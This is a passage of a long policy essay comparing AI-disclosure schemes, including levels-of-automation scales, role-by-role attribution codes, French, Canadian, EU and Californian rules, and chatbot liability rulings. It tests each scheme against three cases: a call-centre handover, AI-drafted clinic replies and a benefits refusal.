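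Level 0 means no AI. Level 1 covers spell-checking and similar clean-up, and Level 2 covers brainstorming and outlines, as long as a person writes the final text. Level 3 work contains some AI material that isn't central to it. At Level 4, the AI contributes as much as a human co-author would, or changes the meaning of the work. Level 5 covers anything that comes entirely from prompts and any document copied whole from a language model, "regardless of subsequent human editing". Level 5 also covers products in which people interact directly with an AI model.

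Creators find their level by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. Early questions, such as whether a generative model contributed ideas or whether the source material contained anything synthetic, separate Levels 0 and 1 from Levels 2 to 5. Creators answer the questions separately for text, audio and visuals, and the highest result becomes the rating for the whole work. A video game with human-written code, human-made graphics and AI music is therefore rated Level 4.

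The highest-level rule is useful in Case A. After the handover, the audio is human but the text comes straight from a language model, so the rating is Level 5. A company couldn't lower the rating by hiring someone to read the model's text. On this point the REAL Rating does better than the laws in Europe and California, which probably require no notice once a person is speaking.

But the first two minutes are also at Level 5, because the customer is talking directly to an AI model. The rating doesn't change when an agent who can waive the fee joins, though that may be the most important change in the call for the customer.

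Case B is also at Level 5, because the clinician changed only the greeting. More careful editing wouldn't lower the rating, because the scale doesn't count edits. In the Dutch trial, 57% of the replies that clinicians started from a draft, or about a third of all their messages, kept no more than a tenth of the AI's text. On a strict reading, those messages would all be "Full AI". If a clinician had instead read the draft, closed it and typed an identical reply in an empty box, the message would arguably be at Level 2.

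Goumiri and colleagues don't explain the editing rule, but there is a reasonable case for it. If editing lowered the level, people could change a few words and claim a better rating, much as telemarketers used the soundboard exemption after their agents had begun to handle several calls at once. A rule based on how much text survives would have problems too, because a small edit can change the meaning. In the norovirus example from the Dutch trial, changing "three weeks" to "four weeks" altered the medical advice.

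Case C is the hardest to place because the scale rates what people make, not what they decide. If the refusal letter reproduces the model's page of reasons, its text is at Level 5. If the caseworker instead clicks to confirm and then writes the letter alone, the model was used only for consultation, so the letter could be at Level 2 even though the model effectively chose the outcome. A claimant would reasonably take a low number to mean that a person had made the decision.

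A six-level scale therefore puts all three cases at Level 5, at least as the organisations currently run them, so it distinguishes between them no better than a yes-or-no label with a low threshold. The scale would still separate them from lighter uses of AI, such as spell-checking a letter, which a yes-or-no label might group with them.

Goumiri and colleagues acknowledge that their system is voluntary and depends on honest reporting. They designed it mainly for things people look at, with markings that go on title pages, video thumbnails and email footers. These markings would work for the clinic in Case B, but the paper includes no spoken version for a phone call.

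### Levels for AI agents

Other scales describe AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role of the user, meaning whoever asked for the work. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI.

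At level 1 the user is an operator, who runs the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who can edit the agent's plan, share out the tasks and take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences, and the user can request changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent turns to only when it gets stuck or needs permission, for example to log in to a database. At level 5 the user can only observe the agent's work and press an emergency off-switch.

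Feng and colleagues also propose independent certification as a remedy for self-reporting. A developer would submit its agent to an independent body, with evidence that the agent never exceeds a given level. The body would run its own tests and issue an "autonomy certificate". The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or setting invalidated it.

The proposed test measures how much help an agent needs, which isn't quite what the certificate is supposed to show. The evaluators first run the agent with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, they class it as level 5. Otherwise they gradually add human involvement until it succeeds. The result reflects the agent's capability, whereas Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far the designer lets it work without the user. A model that can write good replies to patients unaided would be rated level 5, even in a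 clinic that requires a clinician to approve each reply. As models improve, a growing number of closely supervised systems would get the top rating.

Using this scale as a public label would also cause confusion over words. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares it with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's role rather than the user's. In that scale the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while in Feng's the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. Manufacturers have also long defined levels to fit their own industries, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), so a recipient would learn almost nothing from "level 3" alone.

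The next table puts the cases on three of the scales. Some entries are debatable.

| | Case A before the handover | Case A after the handover | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | 7 or higher, depending on who follows the call | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| REAL Rating (0 to 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, or perhaps 2 if the caseworker writes the letter |
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | 4 | 1 | 2 by design, 4 in practice | 4 |

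At the handover in Case A, the call drops at least three levels on two of the scales and stays at the same level on the third. The first two, by Sheridan and Verplank and by Feng and colleagues, grade what the person working with the AI can do, and a human agent who may ignore the suggested lines can do a great deal. The third, by Goumiri and colleagues, grades where the content came from.

Case B shows a weakness in scales based on the operator's powers. The clinician is allowed to rewrite the draft and so formally counts as a collaborator, but someone with forty messages to clear behaves like an approver. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", but do not answer the question.

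### Canada's levels measure the stakes

The Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has four levels, but they are based on how much harm a decision could do, not on how much of the decision the AI makes. Level I is for decisions with little or no effect, where any effect is brief and easy to reverse, and level IV is for decisions with very serious, irreversible effects. The level determines how much a person must be involved. A system may decide without a person directly taking part at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

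Notice to the public also depends on the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to give notice through every channel they use to offer a service. Under an undated draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, departments would give no notice at level I and post a plain-language notice on the website at level II. At level III, people applying online would also get the notice when they applied, with a link to more information about the system. Some of the rules have since changed, so the draft is better evidence of how duties can increase with the level than of what departments must do today.

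The Directive avoids one of the main problems with yes-or-no labels because it doesn't need to separate AI decisions from human ones. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the Directive covers partial automation, including cases in which an officer makes the final decision. Case C would fall under it if a Canadian federal agency ran the programme. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive* sets out revisions that the government proposed in November 2024, which kept the duty to give notice of decisions that a system makes "in whole or in part". The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still tells departments to learn the Directive before they adopt AI.

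Departments work out the level themselves with a questionnaire. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told them to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they didn't know the right one. A department that knows little about its system could therefore end up at a lower level, with fewer duties. Choosing the highest-scoring answer would be safer. Departments do have to publish their results, so outsiders can challenge them.

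Stakes and involvement are separate, and a recipient could want to know about both. An AI-written reply about a clinic's opening hours is at Level 5 of the REAL Rating, just like the advice about blood-pressure tablets in Case B. Canada's approach would distinguish between the two messages, but the patient wouldn't learn from it who wrote either one. It works better as a rule for when an organisation must involve a person than as a description of what that person did.

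### What the levels predict

A level should predict something if it is to be more than a name. The best evidence that levels can do this comes from a 2014 paper by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* combined 18 experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises both with the level and with the move from gathering information towards acting on it. As the degree rose, people and machines together did better on routine work, and people's workload fell, though this effect was smaller. But people did worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of what was going on.

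This trade-off bears on Cases B and C. As the AI does more, the average message or decision may improve, but the operator becomes less likely to notice a bad one. A clinic that reports only its average quality would leave out how often operators miss the bad ones.

However, the damage didn't grow evenly from one level to the next. Onnasch and colleagues found that it was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. The AI has crossed that boundary in all three cases, because it proposes a line, a reply or a refusal. If this one boundary accounts for most of the harm, that supports a yes-or-no label with a better threshold, such as whether the AI recommended an answer, at least as much as it supports ten levels.

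An earlier experiment raises doubts about the order of the levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes that engineers had traditionally given each task to either the person or the machine, and that the levels in between were supposed to keep people involved. Thirty people worked with a simulation at various levels of automation. They benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked properly. They recovered less well from failures if they had played no part in carrying out the actions. Performance was worse when the person and the computer came up with options together than when either did so alone. If the levels formed a smooth scale from human to machine, we wouldn't expect a middle level to be worse than the levels on both sides of it.

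It is also uncertain how far the trade-off extends beyond the laboratory. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the effect. Neither side studied people who answer patients or decide benefit claims. The 2014 finding is still the best available guess for such work, because that work also involves checking a machine that is usually right. But the finding concerns operators' performance, so it isn't evidence that recipients would understand a level or make better choices if they knew it.

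### One number for several questions

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would drop levels altogether. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed several such scales in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and concluded that they weren't particularly helpful to designers. It thought they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists the idea that autonomy has a single dimension as its first myth.

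The broadband company's three kinds of call show why this matters for disclosure. If the calls are ranked by voice, the most human is the one in which a person with no power over the fee reads out the AI's lines. The most human call is different if they are ranked by whether a person can change the outcome. It is then the AI call with a supervisor who can waive the fee, and the call read out by a person ranks level with the unsupervised AI. No single order is right for both questions, and adding more levels to the scale wouldn't change that.

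Endsley (2018) defends the scales in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*, arguing that designers must decide, among other things, how much of the work to automate, and that research on levels gives them some idea of the consequences. That seems right for designers. They can consider the level alongside everything else they know about the system, so it does little harm if the number leaves something out, but a recipient who gets only the number can't fill the gaps.

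Defenders of a public scale have a better reply, which is to grade one thing and say what it is. Feng and colleagues come close to this by grading only the user's role. A company could likewise grade only the human power to change the outcome, from "nobody can" to "the person you are talking to can". The order of the levels would then make sense, and the customer in Case A would learn that the agent who had just come on the line could waive her fee, but not that software was choosing the agent's words.

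## The case for describing each role separately

A role-by-role description covers writing, speaking, reviewing and deciding separately, so the customer in Case A can learn both who is choosing the agent's words and who can waive her fee. This resembles the way Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens assign a separate level of automation to each of four functions.

A clinic makes two phone calls to a patient. In the first, a language model writes the advice, and a nurse checks it and reads it to her. In the second, the nurse writes the advice and a synthetic voice reads it out. Both calls are "mixed" on a scale from "human" through "mixed" to "AI", but the patient has reason to treat them differently. In the first call, she depends on the nurse's check, though she can get answers from a professional. In the second, the advice deserves as much trust as anything else the nurse writes, but her questions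 may go to a machine.

### A six-letter code for AI-assisted text

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) divides AI's part in a piece of academic writing into six facets and rates each one separately, giving a code such as F4 G4 E2 I4 C2 T2.

| Letter | What it covers | Lowest level | Level in the example | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
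| F, Form | Changes to an existing draft | F0: none | F4: reorganising the whole text | F4 |
| G, Generation | How the text came about | G0: a person wrote it | G4: a back-and-forth conversation with an AI | G5: a designed process with several steps |
| E, Evaluation | Checking | E0: none | E2: a person checked part of it | E4: independent or multi-stage checks |
| I, Intent | What the AI was for | I0: nothing, or unspecified | I4: help with ideas and arguments | I4 |
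| C, Control | Who directed the work | C0: a person | C2: a person guiding the AI | C4: a largely automatic process |
| T, Traceability | Records of the process | T0: none | T2: some prompts or excerpts | T4: records that outsiders can verify |

Writers assign the values themselves by choosing the best-fitting description for each letter, and many of the boundaries require judgement. For example, rewording a paragraph is F3, but rearranging the argument is F4. Adding the digits would be meaningless, because a high number means more AI under G and C but better checks and records under E and T.

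The first three letters form a core version for everyday use, with 150 possible codes (5 × 6 × 5). The full six-letter version has 18,750 possible codes. A writer can code a whole document or each paragraph.

The same ratings can produce several kinds of disclosure. The code alone fits in a margin. For a prose statement, software replaces each rating with a stock phrase, so that E2 becomes "partial human review", and adds that the human author remains responsible for the content. The audit version keeps the codes beside their explanations, and the full record can also name the AI tools and point to evidence such as prompts and drafts. At T2 that evidence is incomplete, so an auditor couldn't fully reconstruct how the text was produced.

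This scheme handles Case B better than the REAL Rating, which ignores how carefully the clinician read the draft. In Xexéo's code, a draft the clinician read in full would be E3, and one they skimmed would be E2 at best. The patient has more reason to care about that difference than about any other in the code.

Separate ratings also help when the amount of AI text is misleading about who supplied the ideas. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do) reports interviews with 12 people who work on AI products at a large multinational company. One of them imagined working out an argument alone and having AI put it into words: "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". Such a text could get a high Generation rating without reaching I4, the level for help with ideas.

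Xexéo's own use of the code suggests that self-rating is unreliable. Xexéo produced the paper in a long conversation with an AI and rated it T2 in one section and T3 in another. Both ratings include E3, which means a person reviewed the entire text. But Xexéo describes reviewing the structure and main claims, which sounds more like E2, the level for checking selected parts or aspects. If the scheme's inventor has trouble rating one paper consistently, a clinician with forty messages to clear will probably do worse. Xexéo does say the levels still need testing, including whether different people would choose the same ones.

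The scheme also has gaps. F4 shows that someone reorganised the text but not whether it was the person or the AI, which is a strange omission in a scheme for telling their contributions apart. No letter covers who speaks or who can change a decision, so Cases A and C would need new ones. Xexéo allows additions but warns that each one makes the code more work to fill in.

### AI credits in music and at IBM

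Song credits already list the singer, the lyricist and the producer separately. Spotify backed an industry standard that adds AI to these credits, on the grounds that the use of AI is "a spectrum, not a binary". We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026) reports that a test version started on 16 April 2026 with DistroKid, which musicians use to upload their songs.

Spotify's AI credits apply to individual roles rather than the whole song. Spotify lets distributors send an AI credit for a vocalist, lyricist, instrumentalist or producer if AI generated that contribution entirely. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* quotes the company's explanation that a credit doesn't mean "that the entire track is AI-generated". Spotify recommends against free text, which keeps the credits short and comparable. Listeners can find them in the song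 credits and on the mobile app's playback screen.

This simplicity causes problems, because each role is marked only yes or no, and the threshold for yes is very high. A lyricist who changes one line of an AI's lyrics could argue that no AI credit is due, and the clinician in Case B could say the same after changing the greeting. Disclosure is also optional, so a listener who sees no AI credit can't tell whether people did everything or the record label chose not to mention the AI.

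IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit allows for degrees of involvement. According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, users answer three questions: how much of the work the person did compared with the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit then generates a short or long statement. For messages and decisions, it is a better model than the music credits because it includes approval, which is often the person's only contribution.

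The toolkit works "on the honor system", as IBM acknowledges, so people may choose not to disclose their use of AI. IBM's own software developers were supposed to tag code they had written with an AI assistant, but they were reluctant to, in some cases because they would have been embarrassed in front of their colleagues.

Even an organisation that records the roles accurately may not pass that information on. A design lead told He and Do about a data tool that uses coloured dots to distinguish entries an AI filled in from entries a person approved. Only the people preparing the data can see the dots, because the team left them out of the published table to avoid overloading it.

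### France's "degree and mode" rule

French law has required something close to a role-by-role description since 2017. When an administration bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, it must say so in the decision and explain how to find out more. If the person asks, the administration must supply four kinds of information in a form they can understand, unless that would reveal legally protected secrets.

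The list is in Article R. 311-3-1-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, which the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) introduced. Its first item is "le degré et le mode de contribution du traitement algorithmique" (how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision). The other three are the data and their sources, the parameters and any weights applied to that person's case, and the operations the algorithm carried out. A summary at the top of the decree gives the start date as the day after publication, but the legally operative Article 3 delays it to the first day of the sixth month after publication, which was 1 September 2017.

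The "degree and mode" item suits mixed decisions because an agency only has to know what the model produced and what the caseworker did with it, not how the model works inside. The weights are harder to supply. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report from France's public defender of rights (Défenseur des droits), warns that nobody may be able to determine them exactly for a system that learned from data.

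The duty covers partly automated decisions, as the government confirmed to parliament in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 10* (2018). The explicit penalty applies only to fully automated decisions, which have been void since 1 July 2020 if they lack the notice, according to Etalab (2020), the French state's data office. An agency that keeps a caseworker in the process therefore risks less by leaving the notice out. In May 2020 a tribunal for parking disputes ruled that a missing notice did not invalidate a demand for payment, according to CCSP's *Fiche d'analyse de la décision* (2020).

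The available evidence suggests that compliance is poor. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 test requests made in 2023 to public and private bodies, about algorithms ranging from a metro turnstile to a system that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Only six bodies answered on the substance, and five of those answers were negative. The sixth body, the public employment agency Pôle emploi, sent the source code of a tool for prioritising jobseekers' emails. None of the 14 requests produced a statement of degree and mode, although some relied on other laws.

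Ducros and colleagues also analysed 163 court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which the notice duty came up. Only one court, in Cergy-Pontoise, annulled a decision because the notice was missing. Most claimants were contesting demands to repay benefits and suspected that they had been investigated because of a risk score. Judges usually replied that an official had made the final decision after a check, so the decision was not based on the algorithm. Five rulings faulted claimants for failing to prove that the agency had used an algorithm, although the agency held that information.

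One lawyer represented the claimants in 90% of these cases, and almost all of them concerned benefits, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the French administration. Because they concern missing notices, they also don't show whether a description of roles helps the people who get one. Together with the failed requests, though, they are good evidence that a right to such a description achieves little when an agency can ignore it without consequences.

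The courts' reasoning fits Case C less well, because the model there recommends the refusal itself rather than only choosing whom to investigate. But eight of the rulings imply that the duty applies only when an algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, and on that reading the caseworker's click would remove the duty. Five others, including one from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, apply it to decisions that rest on an algorithm "en tout ou partie" (wholly or partly). That reading is more faithful to the text, which doesn't contain the word "sole". The EU's AI Act also provides for an explanation of the AI's role in decisions involving high-risk systems, and the Défenseur des droits points out that the Act doesn't distinguish between partial and full automation.

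### One sentence for each case

A role-by-role description of each running case fits into one sentence.

- **Case A, spoken by the agent at the handover:** "I'm a person and I can waive fees up to a limit, but software is still listening and suggests most of what I say."
- **Case B, printed under the message:** "An AI wrote this reply after reading your message and record, and a clinician skimmed it, changed the greeting and sent it."
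- **Case C, printed in the refusal letter:** "An AI compared your application with wage records, recommended refusal and wrote the reasons, and a caseworker who could overrule it looked at your file for five minutes and agreed."

Case A needs a separate notice at the start, when the AI is speaking and the agent hasn't joined yet. A yes-or-no label is enough there.

All three sentences contain something the organisation would prefer to leave out. The clinic would probably replace "skimmed" with "reviewed", and the patient would then assume that someone had considered whether the advice was right for her. The agency would be tempted to drop the mention of five minutes. Without agreed meanings for words like "reviewed", a role-by-role description can be as vague as a level on a scale.

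### Short notices with details on request

The sentence for Case A has 24 words and takes about ten seconds to say at 150 words a minute. That is only 2% of an eight-minute call, but it comes when the customer is waiting to hear about her fee. A longer description, with details of the data or the model, would be too hard to follow by ear.

The usual reply to this objection is layered disclosure, in which everyone gets a short notice and anyone who wants more can ask for it. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) built and tested several designs for news articles, including timelines of who did what and a chatbot that readers could question. The 32 participants saw these on a screen, which is a much easier setting than a phone call.

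In Case A, the agent could say "I'm a person, with software suggesting what I say", which takes under four seconds, and explain the rest if the customer asks. The clinic could put one line under its message, with a link to the draft and the clinician's changes. The benefits agency hardly needs to split its description of the roles into layers, because a letter has room for the whole sentence. It could provide the data and the weights on request.

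Under the French decree, an agency that stays silent for a month has legally refused the request. A patient deciding whether to take tomorrow's tablet can't wait that long, so the details in Case B would also have to be available at once.

Layering fails if the short notice doesn't mention the AI, since people rarely ask about something they don't know exists. French senators recognised this in 2016. The original bill gave people a right to information on request but didn't require a notice, and the Senate added one against the government's wishes so that the right would not remain "virtual", as Ducros and colleagues recount. The first layer therefore has to mention AI even when a person is speaking or signing. This makes it a yes-or-no label with a low threshold, so it groups very different messages together. That is less of a problem than with a label alone, because a recipient who wonders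 what "AI" means in her case can find out.

The more serious objection is that these descriptions depend on self-reporting. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people to imagine reading or writing various texts. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the AI had taken the lead, readers saw a greater need for disclosure, while writers saw less. The participants were judging imagined situations, but their answers match the reluctance of IBM's developers and suggest that self-reports will be least reliable when the AI did most of the work.

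A deploying organisation could avoid part of this problem by having its software fill in the description. The call-centre system in Case A has the suggested lines and a transcript of what the agent said, and the clinic's system could compare the draft with the message the clinician sent. Some of the product teams He and Do interviewed had trouble tracing contributions, especially when several people edited a text or moved it between programs. This should be easier in the three cases, where the work can stay within one system. It is less clear whether such logs can also show that a person really considered the content.

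A shorter list of roles than Xexéo's would suit automatic records better. Software can record who wrote the words, who spoke or sent them, and what powers the operator had. It can't easily record what a writer wanted from the AI or who was really directing the work, so Intent and Control are better suited to academic papers than to calls and letters.

Some recipients want a name as well as a list of roles. A research lead told He and Do that users of a data management tool had asked to see who the last human reviewer was, so they could ask that person questions.

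## The case for naming a responsible person instead

Those users wanted a name because they had questions, and a list of roles doesn't tell people whom to ask or whom to complain to. If the advice about the blood-pressure tablet in Case B is wrong, the patient needs someone to correct it, explain what happened and, if it harmed her, compensate her. Knowing that a model wrote four paragraphs and a clinician wrote the greeting won't help her much with that.

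Supporters of naming a responsible person can also argue that whoever reviews a text and adopts it makes it their own. Ministers have long signed letters that officials drafted, and senior lawyers have long signed briefs that juniors wrote. They don't say who drafted the text, because the signature shows who takes responsibility for it. On this view, an AI draft needs no label either, as long as the person who signs it has really reviewed it.

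California took a similar approach to lawyers in September 2026. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a new law that bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. As described, the law still lets a lawyer start from an AI draft, but the lawyer remains responsible for the brief.

### Reviewed text under Article 50(4)

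EU law already lets responsibility take the place of a label for one kind of text. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation must disclose its use of AI to write or alter text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. It may leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission explains both conditions in paragraphs 133 to 138 of its July 2026 guidelines.

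The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and uses it. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy, running automated checks or approving the text at a glance is not enough. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI reviews and edits a set of AI-written articles, and a human editor then checks the grammar. An AI summary of a newspaper article passes if the editor-in-chief has exercised editorial control over it and the publisher takes responsibility.

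The exemption lapses if an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, because people can only adopt the version they saw. Suppose an editor approves a long health article and the publisher's software then rewrites it as a short version for phones. The editor never adopted the short version, so it needs a label or a second review. Publishers therefore have to know which programs can alter a text after approval.

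The rule on responsibility is looser. Someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, but that can be an individual, an editorial board or a company. The public should be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily, but the Commission allows them to appear in a website's terms and conditions. It does not accept the terms and conditions as the only place for an Article 50(1) notice. A publisher may also identify a function instead of a person, so a reader with a question could have to write to an editorial office.

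The exemption covers text only. A publisher that checks a deepfake carefully and takes full responsibility for it must still label it. This difference is reasonable because a properly checked article gives readers accurate facts whoever wrote it, while a realistic fake video makes viewers believe in an event that never took place, however careful the publisher was. Taking responsibility for content can replace labelling it only if the way the content was made doesn't mislead recipients. A personal message from a clinician may not meet that condition.

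None of the three running cases falls under Article 50(4). The Commission excludes private correspondence, even for professional purposes, and gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to write advice for a client. The message in Case B and the refusal letter in Case C each go to one person, and the call in Case A isn't published text. The definition of review is still a useful standard for them. The clinician in Case B would not meet it by spending twenty seconds on the message without checking any facts, nor would a caseworker who confirmed a refusal without comparing the model's reasons with the file.

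### California's rule for patient messages

California has a review exemption that does cover private messages. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. A written message must begin with a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. The disclaimer must stay visible throughout an online chat and play at the start and end of an audio message. Every message must also explain how to reach a human provider or another appropriate person. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

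None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added that exemption after the bill was introduced. The Medical Board of California (2024) described it in August as covering written messages, but the enacted text covers any communication. It would therefore also apply if a nurse reviewed an AI's advice and read it out over the phone.

Suppose the clinic in Case B is in California. Because the patient asked about her health, AB 3030 requires the message to include a disclaimer and contact instructions unless the clinician read and reviewed it. The law doesn't define "read" or "reviewed", but the clinician can hardly have read all four paragraphs in twenty seconds, let alone considered whether they suited this patient. On a strict interpretation, the exemption doesn't apply and the clinic broke the law by omitting the disclaimer. However,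 the law doesn't require the clinic to keep a record of the review. The patient sees a clinician's name and no disclaimer, just as she would if the clinician had spent ten minutes on her question.

AB 3030 contains a weaker version of the exchange in Article 50(4). It doesn't require the reviewer to check facts or the clinic to identify the reviewer, who could be any licensed provider, including one who has never met the patient. The clinician in Case B signs the message, but a clinic could send a reviewed reply in its own name, and the patient would then see neither an AI label nor the reviewer's name.

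Regulators enforce the section. The state can act against licensed hospitals and clinics, and the medical boards can discipline doctors. The section gives the patient no compensation, so if the advice harmed her, she would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

Legislation in 2026 did not change the exemption. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the main new law on AI in health care, which the governor signed on 30 September. The disclaimer for patient messages mentioned in GovBuddy's summary is required by AB 3030, and AB 1979 does not change that requirement. It adds a separate section that requires clinics to take reasonable steps so that licensed providers retain "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when an AI's output informs a patient's care. The section also bans clinics from letting an AI independently do work that legally requires a licence. Reminders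 and other messages that involve no professional judgement are exempt.

Advice on whether to keep taking a tablet clearly involves professional judgement, so AB 1979 probably covers Case B. At twenty seconds each, the clinician's forty messages take about thirteen minutes. A medical board could ask whether a clinic that plans for this pace has taken reasonable steps. The clinic would answer that the clinician could have rewritten any draft, and the bill's wording supports that answer, because it protects the ability to judge but doesn't require anyone to use it. Still, unlike AB 3030, AB 1979 places a duty on the organisation that sets the workload, rather than only regulating how one person handles one message. On the same day, the governor vetoed another bill, GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), which would have stopped organisations from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician failed to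 override the AI.

### Courts and chatbots

The best-known case on who is responsible for an AI's words is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the decision, the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights and applied for the reduction in time. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund.

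The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

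Disclosure played no part in the result. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, so a notice reading "This is an AI" would have added almost nothing. Moffatt needed a company that had to honour the answer or pay for it.

The ruling is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, where Air Canada sent an employee to argue its case and never produced the contract terms it relied on. But a German court has since reached the same result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a May 2026 decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm about a beauty clinic whose chatbot falsely called its two celebrity doctors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the clinic had supplied only correct information for its training. The court held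 that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct, because the clinic ran the chatbot and had enough control over it. The court noted that, after a complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers by giving the chatbot a new instruction and adding a keyword filter, and treated this as evidence of control.

DLA Piper writes that the court held the doctors responsible. According to a summary by another law firm, CMS (*Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026), the defendant was the company that runs the website. A company is often the better defendant for a patient who wants compensation, because it usually has more money than an employee, but its name is a poor substitute for a person's if the patient wants an explanation. The Hamm decision wasn't final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

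LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, applied similar reasoning to search engines later that month. It treated the AI summaries that appear with search results as the search company's own content, and held the company directly liable for false statements in them about other businesses. DLA Piper knew of no comparable US ruling on a company's chatbot as of June 2026. But California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a lawsuit that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else was partly at fault, so the law keeps responsibility with people and companies without settling which of them is responsible.

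All these rulings concern software that answered by itself. It would be odd if a company were responsible for an unsupervised chatbot but not for an employee who read the same words aloud. Suppose the customer in Case A hears that she can leave without a fee and then gets a bill for one. It matters under the EU's disclosure rules whether the AI voice told her so before the handover or the agent did afterwards, but that shouldn't affect her claim against the broadband company. The main practical advantage of a responsibility rule over a label is that the rule needs no threshold between human and AI speech.

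She would still have to prove what she heard. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the company has the only transcript of her call. A right to hold the company to what it told her is much less useful unless she can get that transcript.

The claimant in Case C mainly wants the agency to recheck the income figures and reverse the refusal, so compensation is also the wrong remedy for her, at least at first. A letter signed by a named official with a direct phone number would help her more than a full description of the model, provided the official can reopen the case. If the official can only repeat the model's reasons, she gains only someone to complain to.

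### Care and attention

A signature can mislead people even when the signatory is fully liable. The patient in Case B sees a clinician's name and will assume that the clinician read her message and thought about her dizziness. If the advice is correct, nobody owes her anything, because a claim like Moffatt's requires a loss. But she might have phoned the clinic before taking the next tablet if she had known the clinician spent only twenty seconds on the draft. Disclosure gives her a chance to avoid harm that liability would mostly address only afterwards.

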